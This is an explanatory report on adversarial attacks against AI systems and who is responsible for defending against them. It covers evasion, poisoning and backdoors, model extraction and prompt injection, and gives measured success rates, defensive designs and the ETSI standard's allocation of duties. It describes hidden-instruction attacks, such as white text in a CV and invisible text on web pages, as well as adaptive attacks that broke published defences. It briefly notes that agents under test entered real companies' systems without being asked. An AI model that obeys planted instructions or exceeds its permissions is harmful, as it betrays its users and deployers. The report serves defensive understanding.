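# Who is responsible for protecting AI systems against adversarial attack: legislators, security authorities, companies and security vendors

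## Attacks on AI systems and the parties who can act on them

An adversarial attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the deliberate use of crafted inputs or corrupted data to make the system fail, misbehave or leak information. Fraudsters have worn wigs to get past face recognition checks. In 2016 Twitter users got a Microsoft chatbot to deny the Holocaust in less than a day, and people now hide instructions for AI assistants in web pages, in text too small for humans to see. The company that built the system, the organisation that deployed it and whoever holds the data could each act on a different part of the problem, as could, less directly, security firms, public authorities and lawmakers.

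Most of these systems use machine learning. A developer gives examples to an algorithm, which adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until the model's outputs fit the examples. The developer does not write rules for telling a stop sign from a speed limit sign, so when an attacker finds a stop sign that the model gets wrong, there is no faulty line of code to correct. No known defence fully prevents such errors.

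An AI system is also ordinary software, with passwords and servers that people can attack. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) classes a weakness as an AI weakness if it exists only because the system uses AI, and as a software weakness if it would exist anyway.

Attacks on AI also differ from two related problems. One is the use of AI to attack others, for instance by having a model write personalised phishing messages, where the AI system works as its user wants. The other is the damage an AI agent, a system built on a language model that uses tools and takes actions, can do without instructions. In 2026, for example, agents under test entered real companies' systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers attacks on AI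 and attacks with AI, but not unintended harm. The categories can overlap, since an attacker who hijacks an agent may then use it against somebody else.

### Four kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most widely used vocabulary for the field. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks partly by whether they happen at the training stage, while the model is learning from data, or at the deployment stage, when the finished model handles new inputs.

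In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a deployed model so that the model produces a wrong output. Researchers fooled a sign detector by putting black and white stickers on a road sign. Another team printed spectacle frames that let the wearer avoid being identified by a face recognition system or pass for someone else. Attackers can do this without knowing how the model works inside, by sending inputs, observing the outputs and adjusting. Recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 tries.

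Real attackers tend to use cruder methods than researchers, and much evasion looks like ordinary fraud and takes about as much skill. ID.me, a company that checked identities for several US state workforce agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits. These were attempts, not necessarily successes, and some might have fooled a human clerk too. Prosecutors say a New Jersey man later used wigs to get the same service to accept fake driving licences, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers also found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, made mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images.

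Data poisoning attacks the training stage by planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail in the hope that its spam filter would learn from them and let later malicious messages through. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned abusive language in the same way, because it updated itself from conversations with the public. Both attacks came after release. Training often continues for as long as a system is in use, so a released product can still be poisoned.

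An attacker can also use poisoning to plant a backdoor, a flaw that stays dormant until a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the input. Vassilev and colleagues regard poisoning as hard to carry out because the attacker needs access to the training data. But much of that data now comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, and an attacker may need to poison only a small amount of it. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), although the largest had learned from over 20 times more data than the smallest.

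Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make big models safer. That assumption now looks wrong, at least in the range tested. Anthropic, which took part in the work, adds that the backdoors were simple and triggered low-stakes behaviour. The experiment is good evidence of how few documents an attack needs, but weaker evidence of how much harm those documents could do, or of how models much larger than 13 billion parameters would respond.

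In model extraction, an attacker queries a model to copy it or recover the data behind it. This happens at deployment, for example when a rival sends thousands of questions to a paid online service and trains an imitation on the answers. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a perfect copy is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent one is very hard to compute in general. Partial extraction is realistic, however. Researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models and some of their undisclosed dimensions using only queries. Attackers often want a copy so that they can study it and prepare evasion attacks against the original.

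Usage varies on the second half of that definition. Vassilev and colleagues keep "model extraction" for the model itself and give attacks on the training data their own names, while *Why policymakers worldwide must prioritise security for AI*, a guest post on the OECD's AI site that relies on material from a security vendor, uses "extraction attack" for both. The broader sense is convenient because the attacker's method is the same in both cases, and limiting queries is an obvious countermeasure to both. But a stolen model hurts its owner, while leaked training data may hurt a patient or a customer who never knew the model existed.

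Prompt injection, the newest of the four, targets language models. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types this text into the system, for example to get around a refusal. In the indirect form, the attacker hides it in material the model will read later, such as a web page or a CV. A job applicant might add a line in white text telling the employer's screening tool to rank them first. Both forms target deployed systems. They work because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

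Vassilev and colleagues point out that in indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the system's own user, who has done nothing unusual. This matters a good deal for deciding who is responsible. Researchers have shown that planted text can keep a model busy with a pointless task before it answers, stop it from using its search tool, or make it replace letters with lookalikes so that the next program that processes its output fails.

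How much of this happens outside laboratories is harder to establish. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the usual ways of hiding instructions on web pages: single-pixel or nearly colourless text, page comments and metadata. When Google searched a public archive of web pages for such text, most matches were harmless, and many of those came from research papers and security articles about prompt injection. Among the rest, Google saw malicious cases rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That is a relative figure, and neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint, in a separate search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some people are already sharing tools. Gavish (2026), of Google's generative AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s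 continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone.

### The question of 2018

The question of who should prevent attacks on AI systems is nearly as old as public concern about them. Brundage and colleagues, 26 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, wrote up the results of a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. They already listed poisoning and evasion as unresolved weaknesses, and they included the copying of models through queries among their scenarios of malicious use. In an appendix of questions for further research, they asked, "Is there a clear chain of responsibility for preventing AI security-related problems?"

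The questions around it are still relevant. Which government departments and companies should ideally have which duties? Do liability rules push anyone to take competent precautions? Should governments require defences against manipulated inputs? Does the law punish poisoning and evasion as it punishes hacking, and if it should, how should it treat lawful tactics that resemble them, such as search engine optimisation? Another part of the appendix covers who should be responsible for red teaming (authorised testing in which people or programs play the attacker) and what it would mean to "patch" an AI system.

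They did not answer these questions, saying they preferred to suggest areas for study rather than make detailed proposals that might not work. Their one prediction was that the result would be clumsy if researchers, companies and governments each reacted separately to their own pressures. More specific proposals soon followed, including Marcus Comiter's in 2019.

### The parties, from the inside out

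Assigning responsibility first requires a list of who controls what. For the parties closest to the system, a good starting point is the European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published by the standards body ETSI. The standard defines roles by what people do, so one organisation may hold several. For example, a bank that adapts a model and then runs it on its own computers is both developer and deploying organisation.

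The developer is whoever creates or adapts an AI model or system, roughly the "provider" in the EU's AI Act. The developer alone can retrain the model and knows what went into it. Poisoned data is usually discovered after training, if at all, so ETSI wants developers to record the source of public training data and when they collected it. Without such a record, a developer who hears about a poisoned web page cannot tell whether the model was trained on it.

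The deploying organisation, which ETSI calls the "System Operator" and the AI Act roughly the "deployer", uses the system in its own operations. Only this organisation sees, through its logs, how the system behaves with its documents, staff and customers, and only it can decide to switch the system off there. The developer and the deploying organisation share control over what the system may access, such as mailboxes or databases, so each might leave that to the other.

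The data holder, which ETSI calls the "Data Custodian", decides who may read or change the data that the system depends on, and is the only party able to check that a record has not changed. A system can have many custodians. For text from the open web, the custodian may be a website operator with no connection to the system's developer who does not know that a model was trained on the site, so practically no one fills the role.

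Users, whether employees or consumers, see an odd answer as soon as it appears and know what they asked for. ETSI asks little of them beyond protecting sensitive data, and mostly requires others to inform users.

Further out, the evidence each party sees gets thinner, and the power to make others act eventually grows.

- A security vendor sells testing, filtering or monitoring for AI systems. It can compare attacks across many customers and send all of them the same new filter. Brundage and colleagues saw this advantage in large spam filters, along with its cost, since attackers can buy a security product too and study what it misses.
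- An independent researcher has no product to defend, and can publish failures that a developer or vendor might prefer to keep quiet. One group, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, took 13 published defences against evasion and got round them all.
- A security authority is a public body that advises on or coordinates cyber security, such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the United States. It can put together reports from competing companies, and from different industries, that would never show them to each other.
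- A regulator enforces rules that already exist. It can demand records a company would rather not hand over, and penalise the company for what they contain.
- A legislator sees the least of any single system, but can change the rules themselves, including who pays for an attack and whether planting poisoned data is a crime.

If the applicant's white-text trick from the earlier example works, the recruiter, as the user, sees only a strong candidate at the top of a list. The employer could discover by checking that the text the system read differs from the text on the page, and could have prevented the system from sending interview invitations on its own. The developer could make the model less likely to follow instructions inside documents, though it never sees this CV. A vendor's filter might remove invisible text before the model reads it, and a researcher who had found the same weakness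 earlier might have warned the developer. A regulator could ask the employer for its records afterwards.

Any of these steps would have made the trick less likely to work or less harmful when it did, but none would have removed the underlying weakness. Blame is hard to assign because each party can truthfully say that another could have stopped this CV. Warnings are important because the weakness remains. ETSI requires a developer that cannot resolve a threat to tell the deploying organisation, which must then tell its users. The recruiter should therefore have been told, before opening the list, that a CV can contain instructions to the software reading it.

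## Why some weaknesses cannot be patched

When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can usually correct the code and send out an update. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never get that kind of fix. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, wrote the piece for security professionals. He had noticed that many of them mistook prompt injection for a new version of a problem they already knew how to solve.

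That older problem is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a website takes whatever a visitor types into a search box and pastes it into a line of SQL. A visitor who types SQL instead of a search term can then get the database to run it, and perhaps copy or change everything stored there. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database treats that text as data whatever it contains, so the text can't become a command.

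A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It receives both as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and only predicts which token is likely to come next. Developers can train a model to give priority to real instructions, mark the untrusted text, or run a detector over it. But all of these try to add a distinction that the technology doesn't have, which is why David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever stop prompt injection completely.

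David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" flaw, in which someone without certain privileges tricks a program that has them into acting on their behalf. For example, a recruiter's AI assistant may have permission to send interview invitations, while a job applicant doesn't. If hidden text in a CV gets the assistant to send one, the applicant has used the assistant's permission. In an ordinary program, developers can fix this by making the program check who is really behind each request. A language model can't reliably tell whose words are whose, so it can't make that check reliably, and David C calls it "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore make attacks less likely to succeed and less harmful when they do. Some risk will remain even with every available protection, and if a system can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

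He also worries about timing. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the problem was first described, because websites had adopted databases without protecting them. The defaults changed only after years of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most of their applications, and these models have no equivalent of the parameterised query.

The lack of a built-in boundary between instructions and data does not prove that this weakness cannot be patched, because a model might still learn one. Language models have no built-in boundary between French and English either, yet they rarely confuse the two. However, many people search for text that makes a model mistake data for instructions, while almost nobody tries to make it mistake French for English. Whether the weakness can be patched therefore depends largely on how well a learned boundary withstands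 deliberate attacks, which researchers can test.

### Attackers who adapt

The NCSC links to one such test, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead tailored the attack to each defence and gave the attacker plenty of computing power.

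The attacks took four forms. One used the model's internal numbers to work out which changes to a text would help the attack. In another, a language model proposed attacks and learned from their scores. A third kept the most promising attacks and varied them. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 participants. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, where users try to get forbidden material out of a model, and others to stop prompt injection.

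| Kind of defence | How it works | How often adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the untrusted text, repeats the user's request after it, or adds a protective instruction | Above 95% for all three defences |
| Training on known attacks | Adjusts the model using examples of attacks | 96% to 100% for three defences |
| Filters | A separate model classifies text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for three, 71% for a fourth |
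| Secret checks | Runs a hidden test that injected text should disturb | Every time for one; 76% for the other, or 95% once the attacker knew how it worked |

The training row is probably the most sobering. One of those defences let through 2% of attacks on a standard test, but 96% once the attack was designed for it. People did better than the automated methods. On a subset of scenarios where the search program succeeded 69% of the time, the human participants together succeeded in every one.

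These tests are deliberately hard. Against the filters, for instance, the search program could see how confident the detector was after each try, which someone planting text on a web page normally can't. The team wanted to know whether a defence works at all, and did not study how much effort it takes to beat. The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, since they block unsophisticated attacks, which seem to make up most attacks outside laboratories.

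### Success rates in 2026

Current models do much better than the 2025 defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public contest run by the security vendor Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it.

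All 13 models failed against some attacks. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time when the organisers tried them on the other models, so an attack developed against a strong model is likely to be useful against weaker ones. However, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

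Those models are now a year old. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, it reported results on 1,130 attacks from an early 2026 round, chosen because they worked on many models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These results call for some caution because Anthropic ran the comparison itself and its own model came first. Opus 5.5, released in September, roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reports that its later GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, which would leave nearly 3% succeeding.

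### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

A rate of 1% or less sounds safe, but attackers can try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). To keep that overall chance below 1%, the chance of success per attempt would have to be about 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

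Real attempts aren't independent, and published results show how much this matters. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The others come from Anthropic's July tests.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
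| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overstates the risk in every row, and by a lot when there are many attempts, because some situations are much easier to attack than others and the average rate hides this. Anthropic also let an automated attacker make 200 attempts on Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. With extended thinking (a setting in which the model reasons before it acts), the attacker succeeded in 0.54% of attempts. By the formula, it should have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios, but all of the roughly 15 successes came in a single scenario. An organisation using this model is therefore probably safer than the formula implies, unless its system resembles that scenario, in which case a persistent attacker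 would succeed quickly.

In many attacks, the attacker acts only once. Someone can put a malicious instruction on a public web page and wait for thousands of agents to read it. The expected number of successes is the number of agents that read the page multiplied by the average probability that an agent follows the instruction, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 10,000 agents read the page and that probability is 0.2%, about 20 would be expected to follow it. In the public contest, successes also rose roughly linearly with attempts for every model.

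An attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works, which gives defenders a chance to detect it. David C suggests watching for failed attempts by the system to use its tools, which may be the first sign of an attack.

### The case for more optimism

The NCSC may still be too pessimistic. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training against attacks has produced real robustness when the attacks keep improving during training. That robustness covers only the kinds of attack used in training, but the published defences they broke had mostly been trained on weaker or fixed sets of attacks.

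OpenAI has since done something similar for language models on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained alongside a set of defending models. GPT-Red was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in refusals of legitimate requests. If each generation of attackers can train the next generation of defenders, the success rate may keep falling until prompt injection is a minor nuisance, even without anything like a parameterised query.

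The 0.05% success rate is for direct injections. Indirect injections, which harm innocent users, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack, and that a large set of attacks may be the same attack repeated many times.

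GPT-Red is also evidence that earlier measurements underestimated how vulnerable the models are. In a copy of the public contest, human attackers had succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84%. A low success rate may only mean that the attackers weren't very good. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a working AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, sell a newly ordered item worth over $100 for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

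Anthropic's results for web browsing are perhaps the best evidence that prompt injection can be solved. In 129 test scenarios, with ten attempts in each, attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded 3.70% of the time when the model had no extra protection. With a set of safeguards called auto mode, none succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also notes, however, that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. By a standard statistical rule of thumb (divide three by the number of trials), zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Auto mode also includes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions after the model has decided to take them, so part of the improvement comes from planning for the model's mistakes, as the NCSC advises.

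The small number of known victims is another reason for optimism. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, still puts prompt injection first for language models, although few incidents have been recorded. Perhaps the attacks aren't profitable yet, or victims don't notice them. A human clerk is arguably also an inherently confusable deputy, since fraudsters trick clerks every day, and banks still employ them. This seems right, but banks manage the risk by limiting what one clerk can approve alone, which is more or less the NCSC's advice for AI systems.

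There is good evidence that the success rate of attacks can fall substantially, but no evidence that anyone can guarantee it will reach zero, so any guarantee has to come from outside the model.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code that restrict what the system can do, whatever the model decides. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's CV should be able to do only what the stranger could do.

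Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published one of the first major designs of this kind in 2025. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) then described six general designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

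- An action selector turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service bot of this kind can send you a link to your last order but can't read the order and answer questions about it.
- An agent that plans first and then executes fixes its list of steps before it reads anything untrusted. If you ask it to email today's schedule to your boss, a malicious calendar entry can't make it write to anyone else. The entry can still change what the email says.
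- In a map-reduce design, a separate, isolated model reads each document and returns only something simple, such as a number or a yes or no. A malicious file can lie about itself but can't affect how the system handles the other files.
- A dual-model design gives tools to one model, which never sees untrusted text, and the text to another, which has no tools. Ordinary software carries the second model's results to where they are needed without showing them to the first.
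- An agent can also write a short computer program for the whole task in advance, and have the program call tools and isolated models. Debenedetti and colleagues built a system that works this way.
- Context minimisation removes text that the model no longer needs. A car dealer's chatbot can turn a customer's message into a database search and then delete the message, so that an attempt to talk the bot into a big discount has gone by the time it writes the reply.

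All six make the agent less flexible. An agent that fixes its plan in advance can't change it in response to what it reads, and that ability is a large part of why people want agents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this loss of usefulness but don't measure it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current types of language model can give reliable safety guarantees. Asking a person to approve each sensitive action keeps more of the flexibility, but tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't.

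The designs also give little protection when the system's output is the model's judgement. A CV-screening system could use the map-reduce design, with a separate, isolated model scoring each CV. An applicant who hid instructions in white text could then no longer make the system send an invitation or lower a rival's score, but could still get a high score from the model that reads their CV.

### Evasion and poisoning

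The NCSC's argument about instructions and data applies only to prompt injection. A model that recognises road signs takes no instructions from them, so there is no boundary between instructions and data for an attacker to cross. But evasion has also been hard to defend against. Researchers first described images manipulated to fool models more than a decade ago, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues still consider the problem open. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers regularly break defences published at leading conferences with variants of simple, known attacks.

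Limiting permissions helps less here, because the wrong answer itself often causes the harm. Restricting a car's access to other systems doesn't help once it has mistaken a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The car needs a second source of information, such as a map, and a face recognition check needs a person to review doubtful cases.

Poisoning falls between the weaknesses that can be patched and those that cannot. Nasr and colleagues list defences against poisoning and backdoors among those that later attacks have broken, so there is no general cure. A developer who learns which documents are harmful can still remove them and retrain the model, though this is expensive. Detecting the poisoning is harder than repairing it, especially if the attacker has planted a backdoor. Prompt injection cannot be repaired this way, because the harmful text arrives after training and can take endless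 forms.

### Who controls the rate and who controls the damage

The expected loss from prompt injection is roughly the number of hostile texts a system reads, times the success rate, times the damage from each success. Developers are mostly the ones who can lower the success rate, while the damage depends mostly on whoever decides what the system can access.

Suppose two companies each have an assistant that reads 1,000 hostile messages a year. One uses Opus 5, which had a 0.2% attack success rate in Anthropic's test, and lets it pay invoices of up to £5,000 without approval. That company can expect about two successful attacks a year and losses of up to £10,000. The other uses GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a 3.1% rate, and sets a limit of £100. It can expect about 31 successful attacks and losses of up to £3,100. The real rates would differ from those in the test, but the company with the weaker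 model can still lose less. If it removed the assistant's power to pay, it would avoid these losses at any success rate.

Because some weaknesses cannot be patched, a developer can't carry the whole responsibility for protecting an AI system, and a deploying organisation can't get rid of its share by buying a better model or a product that promises to stop prompt injection. Giving a system only the access its task needs (the principle of least privilege) requires decisions about a particular workplace, which the developer usually isn't there to make.

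The two roles overlap somewhat. Developers increasingly sell finished agents with their own default permissions and safeguards, so they also influence how much damage an attack can do. Deploying organisations affect the success rate by choosing where and how to use a model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while on a graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Settings also affect the success rate, at least for jailbreaks. Researchers at Cisco found that switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of attackers who persisted over several messages, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). None of the public benchmarks or model documentation that Cisco reviewed mentioned such differences.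 A deploying organisation can't decide sensibly about access from a single success rate. It needs the developer to tell it which environment, settings and safeguards the rate applies to, and after how many attempts.

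## How a security standard divides duties between developers and deploying organisations

The ETSI standard for AI security, EN 304 223, is the fullest written attempt to divide duties between developers and deploying organisations. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and most of its 72 numbered provisions specify which party must act.

### From guidelines to a standard

In November 2023 the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* jointly with agencies from 16 other countries, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), which issued the same text. The guidelines are mainly for "providers", meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service. The agencies reasoned that users usually can't see or don't know enough about a system to judge its risks, so providers of AI components should take responsibility for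 the security of everyone further down the supply chain. Where a provider can't remove a risk, it should tell users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component securely.

The UK government then turned the advice into something closer to a rulebook. It consulted on a draft between May and August 2024, and 80% of respondents supported the plan. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) came out the following January. Several of its 13 principles, including the one on securing the supply chain, keep the headings of the 2023 guidelines almost unchanged. But the Code has numbered provisions and defines five kinds of party, whereas the guidelines mostly addressed one. It also adds principles on human responsibility and on disposing of data and models at the end of a system's life.

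The government meant the Code to become an international standard from the start. ETSI published it as a technical specification in April 2025, and national standards bodies then voted on making that a full European standard. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* explains the process from the point of view of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which drafted the Code. The provisions hardly changed between the Code and the standard, though ETSI adjusted some definitions and added notes on how the standard's roles relate to the EU AI Act.

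### Thirteen principles and two verbs

The UK government's Code follows standards bodies in using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The Code and the ETSI standard are both voluntary, so ETSI can't punish an organisation that ignores a "shall", but that organisation can't honestly claim to follow the standard. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement, some alongside recommendations, and 23 contain only recommendations.

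| Phase | Principles | Provisions with a requirement | Provisions that only recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Staff awareness of threats; 2. Designing for security; 3. Assessing threats and managing risks; 4. Human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5. Tracking and protecting assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documenting data, models and prompts; 9. Testing | 22 | 9 |
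| Deployment | 10. Communication with users and others affected | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates; 12. Monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13. Disposing of data and models | 2 | 0 |

Maintenance is the only phase where recommendations outnumber requirements, even though the system is then running and outsiders can send it input. Four of the five provisions on human oversight are also recommendations, whereas the supply chain principle consists entirely of requirements. A company could therefore meet every requirement in the standard and still be much better at choosing a system than at monitoring it.

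### One CV, three companies

Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment assistant on a language model that it rents from a model company. An employer buys the assistant, which reads CVs, ranks them and can email candidates. One CV contains instructions, hidden in white text, to rank it first and invite the applicant to an interview.

The model company and the software firm are developers. The employer is the deploying organisation and also a data custodian, because it controls the applicants' files. The recruiters are end-users. Seven provisions are most directly relevant to the white text.

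| Provision | Who has to act | What the duty means for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6 | Software firm and employer | Give the assistant only the permissions its function requires, and assess the risk of each |
| 5.1.2-7 | Employer and software firm | Investigate a supplier before working with it; preferably also make sure that the supplier follows the standard |
| 5.2.5-1 | Model company and software firm | Test the security of whatever they release |
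| 5.2.5-2 | Employer, with the developers' support | Test the assistant before putting it to use |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developers, then employer | Tell the next party down about threats that the developers can't resolve |
| 5.4.2-1 | Employer | Log what the assistant and its users do |
| 5.2.2-4 | All three companies | Publish a policy for reporting weaknesses |

The rule on permissions is a form of least privilege, and its effect depends on what counts as the assistant's function. The employer bought the assistant partly to email candidates, so permission to send email is "required for functionality" and the provision doesn't forbid it. It would clearly forbid access to the payroll system. Arguably, the email permission should be narrower, such as permission to send one fixed invitation to the address on the application form. The software firm decides whether the product offers that option, and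 the employer decides whether to switch it on.

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), written for the earlier technical specification, gives the example of listing every permission a system has and asking a security specialist what harm the system could do with them, including by using them in the wrong order. In another example, a chatbot may book appointments by itself if staff can cancel them, but a person has to release personalised offers to customers because those carry serious legal and reputational risk. By that reasoning, the recruitment assistant could perhaps send interview invitations on its own, but not job offers.

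Developers test the system before release, and the employer tests it before use. For a chatbot that accepts uploaded PDFs, ETSI's guide suggests testing for instructions hidden in the files. But sharing the developers' findings with deploying organisations is only a "should" in provision 5.2.5-3. The software firm could therefore meet every testing requirement without telling the employer that, say, 3% of hidden instructions got through. The employer would have to discover this itself or ask for the figures before it signs.

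The duty to warn about unresolved threats is firmer, and it clearly covers prompt injection. Developers must communicate the threat, but here too the useful detail is optional, because the standard only recommends describing the likely impact and what to do about it. One sentence in the manual saying that documents may contain malicious instructions would arguably be enough to meet the duty.

Logging has a similar gap. The employer must keep logs, but provision 5.4.2-2 only recommends analysing them. ETSI's guide also advises against storing full prompts and responses unless they are anonymised or needed for troubleshooting, and suggests recording details such as times and session numbers instead. The 2023 guidelines instead recommended that providers log the inputs themselves, within the limits of privacy law. With times alone, the employer might see that the assistant read an application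 at 10:04 and sent an invitation at 10:05, before any recruiter had looked at it. To learn why, someone would have to open the original CV, so the log is of little use if the employer has deleted that file.

If a recruiter finds the white text, the employer could simply disable the affected function and tell its staff why, as an organisation does in a very similar case in ETSI's guide, where a prompt injection attack leads it to turn off the email function of its hiring chatbot. Each company must have a policy for receiving reports, but no provision obliges the employer to tell the software firm about the attack, or the software firm to tell the model company. Under the standard, warnings, updates and test results pass from developers towards users, with no matching duty in the other direction. The software firm's other customers could go on reading CVs that use the same trick. The 2023 guidelines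 did ask providers to share lessons with others and to alert the wider community when needed.

### "Withstand", and the risk that remains

Under provision 5.1.2-2, which sounds absolute, developers and deploying organisations "shall ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". But under provision 5.1.3-4 they are to recognise that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls they apply. If "withstand" means that no attack ever succeeds, no assistant that reads strangers' CVs complies, because some attacks succeeded against every model in the public contest described earlier.

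ETSI's guide supports a more workable reading of "withstand". Its advice on the term assumes that organisations don't always prevent breaches and so have to plan for them. On that reading, an assistant withstands the white text if the fooled model can do little harm and the employer can detect the problem and recover. The drafters probably meant this, since the two provisions otherwise contradict each other. This reading works for the emails but, as with the restrictive designs described earlier, not for the ranking.

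Hall describes the provisions as "clear, testable requirements", and many of them are. For example, an auditor can quickly check whether a company has published a disclosure policy. But ETSI does not define "withstand" in terms of a success rate, number of attempts or type of attacker, so two companies with very different levels of protection could both claim to comply.

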